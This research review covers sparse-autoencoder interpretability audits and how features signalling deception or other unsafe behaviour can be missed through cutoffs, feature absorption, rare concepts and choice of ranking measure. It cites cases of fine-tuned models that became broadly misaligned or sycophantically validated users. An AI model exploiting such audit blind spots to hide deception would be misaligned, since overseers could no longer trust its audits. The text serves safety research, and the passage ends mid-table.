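# Safety-relevant information in low-ranked features, feature combinations and unexplained error

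## How does an audit get from a model's activations to a short list of features?

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into more text by computing many intermediate numbers. Interpretability is the field of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from those numbers rather than from its answers alone. One practical use is the interpretability audit, which examines a model's internals to support a claim about its safety, such as that the model is not lying or that it will refuse a dangerous request. Auditors usually argue from a short list of perhaps ten or a hundred items, each with a readable label, rather than presenting all the internals. The information that matters most for safety may be missing from that list, and seeing how it could be lost requires tracing each step from the model's numbers to the list.

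### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds an activation for each token, which is a vector (an ordered list) of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many audits examine the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a running sum to which each layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

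Activations are hard to interpret one number at a time. In some parts of the network each number is the output of a single neuron, and a neuron that responded only to French text would be easy to label, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. If a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and a little overlap is tolerable, it can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons. They called this superposition and built networks small enough to study it directly. One had five input features to store in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important.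 When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature now looks like faint activity in its neighbours. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, when there are more features than neurons, neurons have to respond to several features at once.

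Neurons may still be useful units for an audit. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, accounted almost completely for how the model matched verbs to their subjects. This explanation is about as compact as one built from the units of a sparse autoencoder, the tool many researchers use instead. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons themselves, one step before the output of a layer's neuron block, which earlier comparisons had used. Using neurons also avoids the problem that a sparse autoencoder leaves part of the computation unexplained.

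### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, or a "latent" in some papers. A feature has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input. Nearly all features have zero strength on nearly all inputs. A feature fires when its strength is above zero.

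The SAE begins by giving every feature a score. In the standard form, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) sets out, the encoder subtracts a constant vector from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with a set of weights belonging to the feature, and adds a constant. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. It is large when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.)

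Selection then turns scores into strengths and sets most of them to zero, using a rule called the encoder cutoff. Early SAEs kept every positive score and relied on a penalty during training to make positive scores rare. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest positive scores and discards the rest. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, uses public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, that keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token. The feature ranked seventeenth gets a strength of zero, however close its score is to the sixteenth. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that a feature can therefore drop to zero because other features outranked it, even though the evidence for it in the activation has not changed.

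Other designs set the cutoff differently. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) pool the allowance of active features over a batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can have more features than a simple one. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. The choice affects what an auditor can find. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every selection rule assumes concepts have a certain geometry, and that a concept with a different geometry may never get a feature that fires for it.

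Finally the SAE rebuilds the activation. It multiplies each surviving strength by its feature's direction, sums the results and adds a constant vector, the bias. The rebuilt activation never quite matches the original. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the mismatch as a term of its own, and this makes the equation exact:

**h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + e**

Here h is the activation, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, b is the bias and e is the reconstruction error. Some papers call e the residual error or "dark matter". In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, e accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the activation's variance.

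SAE training minimises the squared length of the error e while keeping the number or total strength of active features low. This objective favours whatever makes up most of the activation's length and includes no term for whether the model is lying.

### How a score divides among the features

Many safety questions have yes-or-no answers, and the simplest tool for finding them is a probe. A researcher collects activations from, for example, honest and deceptive responses, and fits a vector w so that its dot product with an activation h, w·h, is positive for one kind and negative for the other. This signed score is called the margin. A dense probe uses the whole activation, while a k-sparse probe uses at most k SAE features.

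Put the SAE's equation in place of h, and the margin splits into a sum, because a dot product distributes over addition:

**w·h = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b + w·e**

Each feature contributes its strength times its alignment with w. The strongest feature in the activation contributes nothing if its direction is at right angles to w. A weak feature contributes little, but enough weak features with the same sign will outweigh a few strong ones. The last term is the part of the score that the features don't account for. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) use this split to break down a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, but they write it as an approximation, with only the sum over features on the right-hand side.

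If an auditor compares two prompts, the bias cancels and only differences remain:

**w·(h′ − h) = Σ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(w·dᵢ) + w·(e′ − e)**

The same arithmetic applies approximately to the model's own choice between two answers. The margin between them is the score the model gives to "True" minus the score it gives to "False". It depends on h through all the remaining layers, so it is not a linear function of h. Its gradient g, the slope with respect to each entry of h, gives a linear approximation near the current activation, and g can replace w. The resulting estimate, called attribution, is a feature's difference from some baseline value times the slope along the feature's direction. One backward pass through the model covers every feature at once. Attribution assumes that the slope is constant between the baseline and the feature's current value. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging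 misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, warn that it does badly where the slope changes over this range, as on the flat part of an S-shaped curve.

### The steps of an audit

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, of OpenAI, describe a broadly typical procedure. Their model had learned to give inaccurate health information and then begun to misbehave much more widely. They first collected 35 contrasting pairs of completions. Each pair came from one prompt and had one acceptable completion and one misaligned one.

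Next they ranked the features in their SAEs, which typically have two million each. For each feature, they computed the attribution towards the bad completion and towards the good one, took the difference, and averaged it over tokens and pairs. They kept the 100 features with the largest averages. To interpret these features, they looked at the words closest to each feature's direction. For some of the highest-ranked features, these words were "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". They also had GPT-5 describe the passages that activated the top feature most strongly.

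They then tested the 100 features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activation, or subtracting it, and letting the model continue writing. GPT-5 graded the results. Other auditors use ablation at this step. They subtract the feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ, or set the feature to its average value, and see how the model's behaviour changes. The published account plots the effects of the 100 features and examines one closely, a "provocative" feature that steered a well-behaved model towards misalignment more strongly than any other.

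A list of 100 features out of two million keeps one in 20,000. Auditors narrow the list this far because steering requires new completions and new grades for each feature, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe it as too resource-intensive to run on all of them. The list depends on the measure used to rank the features. Auditors use raw activation strength, difference in strength between two prompts or two models, alignment with a probe, and attribution, and these give different lists. Some auditors start from concepts instead. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using contrasting pairs to find features for listed concepts such as deception, then flagging training transcripts on which those features fired unusually strongly.

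### Where information can drop out

The encoder applies its cutoff before an auditor sees any features. A feature that falls below the cutoff gets a strength of zero, and whatever it would have contributed goes into the error e, along with every concept the dictionary has no entry for.

The report cutoff is the rank below which the auditor stops listing or inspecting features. Low-ranked features, those below the cutoff, are still in the SAE's output at their proper strength and would appear in a longer list.

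Both cutoffs are called "top-k", so a sentence such as "we examined the top 16 features" can mean two things. For Li, the top 16 are the features selected at one token, where all others are zero. For Tiwari and colleagues, they are the 16 features in the whole dictionary that rank highest by alignment with a probe, regardless of how strongly they fire or whether they fire at all. A longer list can recover the omitted features only in the second case. An audit can also avoid one cutoff and keep the other. Dupre la Tour and Mossing skip the encoder and rank features by how far the full activation extends along each feature's direction. This avoids the encoder cutoff, but the report cutoff still removes all but 100 features.

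Audits also lose information because they mostly label, steer and ablate features one at a time. If many features each have an effect too small to notice, each fails its test, and the group is never tested together. Features may also interact, so that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Single-feature tests can't measure that combined effect, however many are run.

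Finally, the error term has no entries, so an auditor can't rank, label or steer anything in it. But an auditor can measure how much worse the model's predictions get without it. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) does this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and running the remaining layers as usual. This measurement doesn't show what the lost information was about.

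### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A probe separates honest answers (negative margin) from deceptive ones (positive margin). Three features describe the topic of the conversation and fire equally on an honest and a deceptive prompt. Twenty weak features fire only on the deceptive prompt. All directions have length one and are at right angles to each other (orthonormal). The bias contributes −1 to the margin on both prompts, and the reconstruction is perfect.

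| Feature | Strength, honest prompt | Strength, deceptive prompt | w·dᵢ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic B | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of 20 weak features | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The 20 together | | | | 2.0 |

The margin goes from −1 to +1, which flips the probe's classification. On the deceptive prompt, the squared strengths sum to 81 + 49 + 25 = 155 for the topic features and 20 × 0.25 = 5 for the weak ones, so the entire deception signal makes up about 3 percent of the total (5 of 160).

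An auditor who lists the three strongest features gets the three topics on both prompts and sees no difference between the prompts. Ranking by difference or by attribution is better, because the topics drop to zero. But a top-3 list still can't show the whole group, and the three weak features that fill it account for only 0.3 of the 2.0. Ablating one weak feature lowers the margin from +1 to +0.9, and ablating all three on the list lowers it to +0.7. The auditor has to ablate eleven to change the verdict.

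If the SAE keeps only eight features per token, the topics and five of the weak features survive, and the other fifteen weak features go into e. The reconstruction accounts for all but 2.3 percent of the squared strength, but its margin is −0.5, which gives the wrong verdict. The strengths in the example are plausible for this purpose. In the public TopK SAEs that Li measured, the encoder cutoff was 6 to 15 percent of the largest score at the same token, and a weak feature's strength of 0.5 is 5.6 percent of the largest strength, 9.

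The example relies on the favourable assumption that all twenty weak features push in the same direction. If their signs were random, their contributions would mostly cancel, typically leaving a shift of about 0.45, which is too small to change the verdict. Only measurement can show whether weak features in real models line up or cancel. Real directions also overlap, so removing one feature removes part of its neighbours.

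### Present, used, shown

A dense probe that scores well on fresh examples is good evidence that the information is present in the activation, but finding out whether the model uses that information takes an intervention. Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 features that ranked high both for alignment with their truth probe and for influence on the model's answer, which flipped 13 percent of the model's True/False answers. Ablating 16 features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating 16 random features flipped 1 percent. Much of what the probe had picked up therefore had little effect on the answer.

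A report can omit information even when the activations contain it and the later layers use it. If the later layers don't use the twenty weak features, a list without them still explains the model's answer correctly, and the auditor has only missed a possible way to detect lies. If the later layers do use them, the list leaves out the cause of the answer.

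## Can a safety-relevant feature be missing from the dictionary or fall below its cutoff?

An auditor may not see a feature that would reveal a lie, either because its score fell below the encoder cutoff on a given input or because the trained dictionary doesn't contain it.

### The encoder cutoff

Since a TopK SAE selects features by rank, the gaps between scores matter. Huang and colleagues define the top-k margin as the gap between the last score that makes the cut and the first that doesn't:

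**m = a₍ₖ₎ − a₍ₖ₊₁₎**

Here a₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th largest score. When m is tiny, a slight change in the activation can swap the two features. Huang and colleagues call an input "near-cutoff" if m is below 0.01. Each active feature also has its own margin, which is its score minus the cutoff.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of thin margins by rewording texts. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it fires on a paraphrase, given that it fired on the original. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and human reviewers checked that they kept the original meaning. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, using three dictionary sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features) and three values of k, with three SAEs for each of the nine combinations. They counted a feature as rare if it fired on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations.

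| Features kept (k) | Rare-feature sensitivity | Near-cutoff inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from smallest to largest. Reconstruction improved as k rose, with mean squared error in the largest dictionary falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing among these SAEs by reconstruction would have meant picking those with the least dependable rare features.

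A feature's margin predicted whether paraphrasing would switch it off. Huang and colleagues sorted about 37,800 instances of active features into eight equal groups by margin. Paraphrasing switched off 94.1 percent of the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6 percent of the group farthest from it. Across all eight groups, it switched off about half of the instances. The instances came from features of every frequency, not only rare ones. The pattern also appeared in a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, where the drop rate ranged from 61.8 percent for features nearest their thresholds to 1.5 percent for those farthest away.

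Raising k in a fixed SAE can only let more features through, but it moves the cutoff down the ranking to where scores are packed more closely, which is why the near-cutoff share grows. The added features have weak scores, with other features scoring just below them. At large k, the k-th score is often negative, and the SAE sets negative scores to zero, so a feature can be in the top k and still not fire. Part of the fall in sensitivity also comes from how it is measured. A feature that would be zeroed at k = 32 on both the original and the paraphrase is left out of the average, while at k = 128 it may fire on one and not the other. An auditor might still prefer a feature that fires inconsistently to one that never fires, but it would be an unreliable warning signal.

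Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the fault during training. Forcing wide margins halved the near-cutoff share, but it quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered rare-feature sensitivity from 0.585 to 0.428. A narrower penalty worked better. It applies when a feature is active on the original text but does not clearly outscore the eight features just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. On 1,712 held-out pairs, this penalty raised rare-feature sensitivity by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, and left the reconstruction almost unchanged. Rare features still disappeared on about 44 percent of paraphrases, and on Gemma-2-9B the penalty made no real difference (−0.8 points).

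Some of the gain may not reflect meaning. In a separate check, the share of rare features that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share that were active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text rose almost as much, from 0.452 to 0.507.

The study measured rare features without selecting them for relevance to safety. It also excluded from its averages any feature that fires on less than 0.5 percent of activations, and a feature for planning a deception, for example, might well fire that rarely. Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations into a single vector before measuring sensitivity, whereas auditors usually read features token by token. They leave open whether the dropped features correspond to lost concepts.

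Losing one weak feature, like one of the twenty in the invented example, rarely changes a probe's margin much. The cutoff is most harmful when an auditor treats one feature's firing as a yes-or-no test.

### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and the training objective determines which ones it learns. Suppose a concept appears in a fraction p of the training tokens, and a feature for it would reduce the squared error by s² each time. Adding the feature then lowers the average squared error by p·s². A feature for a concept found in one token in 100,000 must therefore reduce the error a thousand times as much per appearance as a feature for a concept found in one token in 100 to lower the average by the same amount. The choice of training text strongly affects which features the dictionary learns because it determines p.

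Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave an early demonstration with refusal in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a large web-text dataset, and the other using chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 features and otherwise identical settings. They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, from a few features of each SAE. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to rebuild the direction more accurately than a single feature of the chat SAE did.

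This problem barely showed in the usual quality scores. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75 percent of the variance and the chat SAE 81 percent. The web-text feature closest to refusal often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to track mentions of harm rather than an upcoming refusal. The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat data run through the base model, which had not been tuned for chat, captured the refusal direction better than one trained on web text run through the chat model. Kissane and colleagues used one small model, one SAE per dataset and an early SAE design, so the figure of 32 is weak evidence about current SAEs.

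In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a low-frequency domain and ask which SAE settings yield the most safety-related features. They trained SAEs on one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using queries and responses about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. To find relevant features, they had a language model rewrite each query without the harmful concept, and kept features that fired mainly on the original. Another model then described each feature. The counts below are for SAEs on the output of the layer's neuron block.

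| Features kept (k) | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The most accurate SAE had no safety features. It reconstructs 2,048-dimensional activations with 2,000 features active at a time, so it is barely sparse and can copy an activation without isolating any concepts. A reconstruction that accurate must still contain the information about violence or terrorism, but no single feature represents it in a form an auditor could label.

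Weng and colleagues attribute the decline to safety topics occupying only a small part of the model's representation. They argue that as k grows, the features spread out and fewer fall in that part. Rarity in the training text can't fully explain the decline, because they trained on text about these topics. Their counts depend on the thresholds they set for keeping a feature and cover only harmful subject matter. They note that their feature database doesn't yet include deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals.

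### Feature absorption

A feature in the dictionary can still respond weakly to some relevant inputs. Weng and colleagues found three features that fired on the addresses of adult websites. These features barely fired on onlyfans.com, although the model identified the site as adult content with high confidence. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model relied on features they hadn't observed, or that it linked the site only weakly to explicit content.

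A known fault called absorption produces gaps of this kind. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell that word. Instead, a different feature, which fired on forms of the word "short", supplied the first-letter information. Its direction had about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with a probe for the letter S, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much to the probe's margin.

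They confirmed by ablation that the model used this contribution. Ablating the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the S component from the feature's direction before ablating it. The model was therefore using spelling information from a feature whose label doesn't suggest spelling. An auditor who ranked features by alignment with the probe would also have placed this feature well below the main one.

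This happens because the training objective rewards sparsity. An SAE can represent "short" with two features, one for the word and one for the letter, or with a single feature whose direction is the sum of both. Both options give a perfect reconstruction, but the second uses one fewer feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When they changed the data so that one concept occurred only alongside another, more general one, the general concept's feature stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present.

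They then found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The rates they measured are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the main features were completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of standard tests for SAEs, extended the measure to partial absorption and to absorption spread across several features, after manual inspection revealed cases the original measure had missed.

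Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most where someone needs a feature to track a behaviour fully, and they give deception as an example. A "deception" feature could fail to fire on false expense claims because a feature for expense claims had absorbed that case. An auditor who looked only at the texts on which the deception feature fires most strongly would miss this gap. Their experiments did not show this for deception, however. They tested absorption on the first letters of words, which they chose because the right answer is always known.

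Specific concepts can also disappear into general ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and derive when it pays. Take a family of concepts, such as kinds of fruit, in which each member's direction is a shared parent direction plus a deviation of length α that is its own. Suppose that n members are active together and that each active feature costs λ. Giving every member its own feature costs nλ and leaves no error. Using the parent alone costs only λ but leaves a squared error of nα², because the n deviations are at right angles to one another. The parent alone is cheaper when

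**λ ≥ α²n/(n − 1)**

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and about 0.28 for ten. A single active member has no threshold, because its own feature incurs the same penalty as the parent and leaves no error. The dictionary therefore loses small distinctions within a family first. If "the model is discussing deception" and "the model is deceiving" differ only slightly from a large shared direction, a sparse dictionary may well merge them. Zhang and colleagues tested everyday nouns, so their results don't establish how large that difference is in real models.

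Their formula did well on artificial data, where SAEs switched from separate features to the parent close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model, the structure of noun families followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Zhang and colleagues had planned to score single features, but switched to whole families after finding that family size dominated the original score. They finalized the new method before applying it to the families behind these two figures, which makes the result more credible than if they had adjusted the measure along the way.

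### Concepts with the wrong geometry

More training text wouldn't help if none of the SAE's features could take the shape of the concept. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out which shapes a feature can take in each SAE design. In ReLU SAEs (the early kind that keeps every positive score) and JumpReLU SAEs, a feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others, a property called linear separability. For example, if a mild and a strong form of a concept lie along the same direction, with the strong form farther out, a feature pointing in that direction can fire on the strong form alone but can't fire on the mild form without also firing on the strong one.

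Hindupur and colleagues built a two-dimensional version of this problem from clusters of points at different distances from the centre. They scored each feature by F1, which is high when the feature fires on most of a concept's points and few others, and is 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that wasn't separable.

TopK SAEs allow more flexible regions because whether a feature fires depends on the other features' scores. Their weakness is that k is fixed. In a second test, the clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. SpaDE, an alternative design, scores each feature by the activation's distance from a learned point and lets the number of active features vary. It reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the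 first test and adapted to the clusters' different dimensions in the second.

Apart from these artificial clusters, the tests used a vision model and a small model trained on an invented grammar, and none of them concerned safety behaviour. The separability problem also cannot explain why an SAE misses something that a linear probe finds. A linear probe draws a flat boundary, as a ReLU feature does. If a dense probe reliably detects deception, then deception is close to linearly separable in those activations, and a ReLU feature could in principle draw the same boundary. If an SAE misses it, the cause must be something else, such as rarity, absorption or the fixed k.

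The encoder may also cause a feature to be missed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that finding the right sparse combination is hard even when the dictionary is known, and that earlier work needed a specialised recurrent network to do it well. The usual SAE encoder is much simpler, so a dictionary could contain the right direction while the encoder fails to activate it.

### How far better SAEs help

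Many of these losses come from choices that developers can change. Kissane and colleagues concluded this about training data, because training on chat text recovered the refusal direction. They also cite work by Bricken and colleagues, who added synthetic text about bioweapons to an SAE's training mix and obtained more features about bioweapons. This remedy requires knowing in advance what to add, so it suits refusal and bioweapons, for which examples are easy to collect, better than a form of deception that nobody has anticipated. Suitable data may also not be enough, since even with such data the number of safety features in Safe-SAIL ranged from 1,160 to none depending on k.

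The best evidence on dictionary design concerns absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains one dictionary as a series of nested ones. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. A general feature in the smallest dictionary has to fire on "short" itself, because that dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the specialised features that come later. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. Training took about 50 percent longer, and reconstruction was slightly worse (70 percent of variance explained, compared with 72).

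Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such faults come from the training objective and aren't fundamental limits of SAEs. The tenfold reduction in "short" absorption strongly supports this, but they measured it on first letters, as Chanin and colleagues did. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues also suggests a drawback. If nesting guarantees the parent a feature, each specific deviation is worth its own feature only while λ is below α², compared with α²n/(n − 1) in an ordinary SAE, so specific distinctions are lost at a lower λ. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, supported so far by artificial data. If it holds in language models, Matryoshka training would protect a general "deception" feature but make it harder to keep one for a particular kind of deception.

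Developers have already adopted both remedies. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) credits Matryoshka training with fixing certain flaws in the first release, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that every SAE trained on a base model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. An auditor still has to choose among three levels of sparsity, with targets of roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active features per token (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). The experiments on k suggest that this choice could change which safety features the auditor finds, and reconstruction scores are a poor basis for making it.

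## Do the top-ranked features include the ones that decide the outcome?

A feature can be in the dictionary and fire on the right input but still rank too low to appear in the auditor's report. Its rank depends on the measure the auditor uses. Four measures are common, and they can rank the same features very differently.

### Four ranking measures

The simplest measure compares how strongly a feature fires on two sets of texts, such as deceptive and honest answers:

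**Difference in mean activation: Dᵢ = mean of fᵢ on deceptive texts − mean of fᵢ on honest texts**

Some auditors compare how often a feature fires instead of how strongly. Either way, the score measures only the feature's activity, not whether later layers respond to it.

Alignment with a probe uses the probe's direction w and the feature's direction dᵢ:

**Probe alignment: Pᵢ = |w·dᵢ|**

Both directions are fixed, so a feature has the same score on every input, even on inputs where it doesn't fire.

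The gradient measure puts g, the gradient of the model's own margin, in place of w:

**Gradient: Gᵢ = mean of |g·dᵢ|**

This estimates how far the margin would move if the feature's strength rose by one unit. It also ignores how strong the feature actually is. Attribution takes that into account through the feature's distance from a baseline cᵢ, usually zero or the feature's average strength:

**Attribution: Aᵢ = mean of (g·dᵢ)(fᵢ − cᵢ)**

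The table below applies all four to invented numbers. A positive margin favours a deceptive answer, and the baseline is the feature's strength on the honest prompt.

| Feature | Strength, honest prompt | Strength, deceptive prompt | Difference | w·dᵢ | g·dᵢ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | **6** | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | **1.0** | 0 |
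| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | **1.2** |

Each measure ranks a different feature first. If the slopes stay constant, returning D to its honest value lowers the margin by 1.2, while returning the other three to theirs lowers it by 0.4 in total. An auditor who reported only the top feature would find D only if they ranked features by attribution.

Feature C doesn't fire on either prompt, so it can't have contributed to the answer, but turning it up would move the margin faster than turning up any other feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw this distinction between features that could cause a completion and features that did. An auditor who wants to explain a past lie needs attribution, preferably computed on text the model wrote itself, while one who wants to know how somebody could make the model lie may prefer the gradient.

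Rankings in real models can differ just as much. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) examines an image model in which the feature ranked second by attribution ranked 146th by gradient alone. Its gradient was only a quarter of the top feature's, but it fired very strongly.

### Why activity is a poor guide to cause

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared ranking features by activity with ranking them by attribution. An earlier OpenAI project had ranked features by how much their activation differed between a misaligned model and a well-behaved one, then steered with the highest-ranked features, so it didn't test any that the ranking missed.

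They used two misbehaving models. One was the model trained on inaccurate health information, with its 35 pairs of completions. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs for it. They steered each model with the top 100 features by difference in attribution, and also with the 100 whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

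In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and the average effect was larger. The "provocative" feature ranked first by attribution and had the strongest effect in both cases. It raised misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent.

Ranking features by how much their activation changes after retraining can miss the ones that cause the behaviour under investigation, because retraining also changes many unrelated features. For example, training a model on medical text may make its medical features more active, whether the advice in the text is good or bad. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to identify even fewer causes when the training covers a wider range of behaviours.

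However, the activation list came from comparing two models, while the attribution list came from comparing two completions from one model. Some of the improvement may come from this better-matched comparison rather than from the measure. The experiment also can't show how many effective features were missing from both lists, because nearly all of the two million features were on neither.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that the problem is general. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations only in certain directions. Two models can give the same output at every activation those prompts produce, but respond differently to movement in a direction the prompts never vary. Any score computed from activations and outputs will be identical for the two models, even though steering in that direction will affect them differently, possibly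 with opposite signs. So no such score can determine what steering will do. The gradient can reveal the difference because it comes from the model's own computation.

Suppose two features always fire together at equal strength, and the model uses only one of them. Both will have the same correlation with the output, but ablating the unused one won't change the output.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 34.9 percent to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by an importance score based on activations. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 percent, even though ablating the top feature altered the activation four times as much. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

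Their broader tests cover four models and eleven tasks, including factual recall and arithmetic. When ablating a feature had any effect, gradient estimates predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions from a linear probe were correct in only 17 to 35 percent. The probe did worse than guessing because it often predicted no effect, which counted as wrong. It used activations only at the final token, and many features fired only at earlier tokens. In three of the four models, 29 to 37 percent of the features examined had an appreciable estimated effect, but the probe predicted an effect at or near zero. An auditor who ranks features by their activity at the last token of a prompt could likewise miss features that affect the outcome but fire only at earlier tokens.

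Readable labels can make it harder to find the features that decide the outcome, because auditors usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, and those texts may not show how it changes the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features separately on how well they match their input and how strongly they change the output. Features that scored high on both were rare. One feature in an early layer fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 out of 1, but an output score close to zero. Turning it up moderately had no relevant effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". A feature in a later layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair.

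In the two Gemma models studied, features in the first half of the layers mostly resembled the "primary" feature, while those in the last third were more like the "hair" feature. Discarding features with low output scores raised one Gemma-2-9B layer's steering score on a standard benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546. A list of features with clear labels may therefore describe the model's input better than its upcoming output.

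### A truth probe and the model's answers

Tiwari and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to a safety question. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions incorrectly and recorded whether it called each statement true or false. A truth probe on the same activations separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They ranked all 16,384 features in an SAE twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's True/False margin.

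Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. The overlap was 7 of the top 50, 12 of the top 100 and 22 of the top 200. The expected overlap in the top 16 by chance is 0.02 features, so the rankings are related, but an auditor using one would miss most of the top features in the other.

Their ablations of 16 features at a time covered five sets of features. The table below gives averages over five runs. The shared set consists of features that both measures rank high. To build the activation-aware set, they trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature so that the weighted contributions fᵢ(w·dᵢ) added up to the probe's margin, with a penalty to keep the weights small. They then took the 16 features with the largest weights.

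| Features ablated (16 in each set) | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
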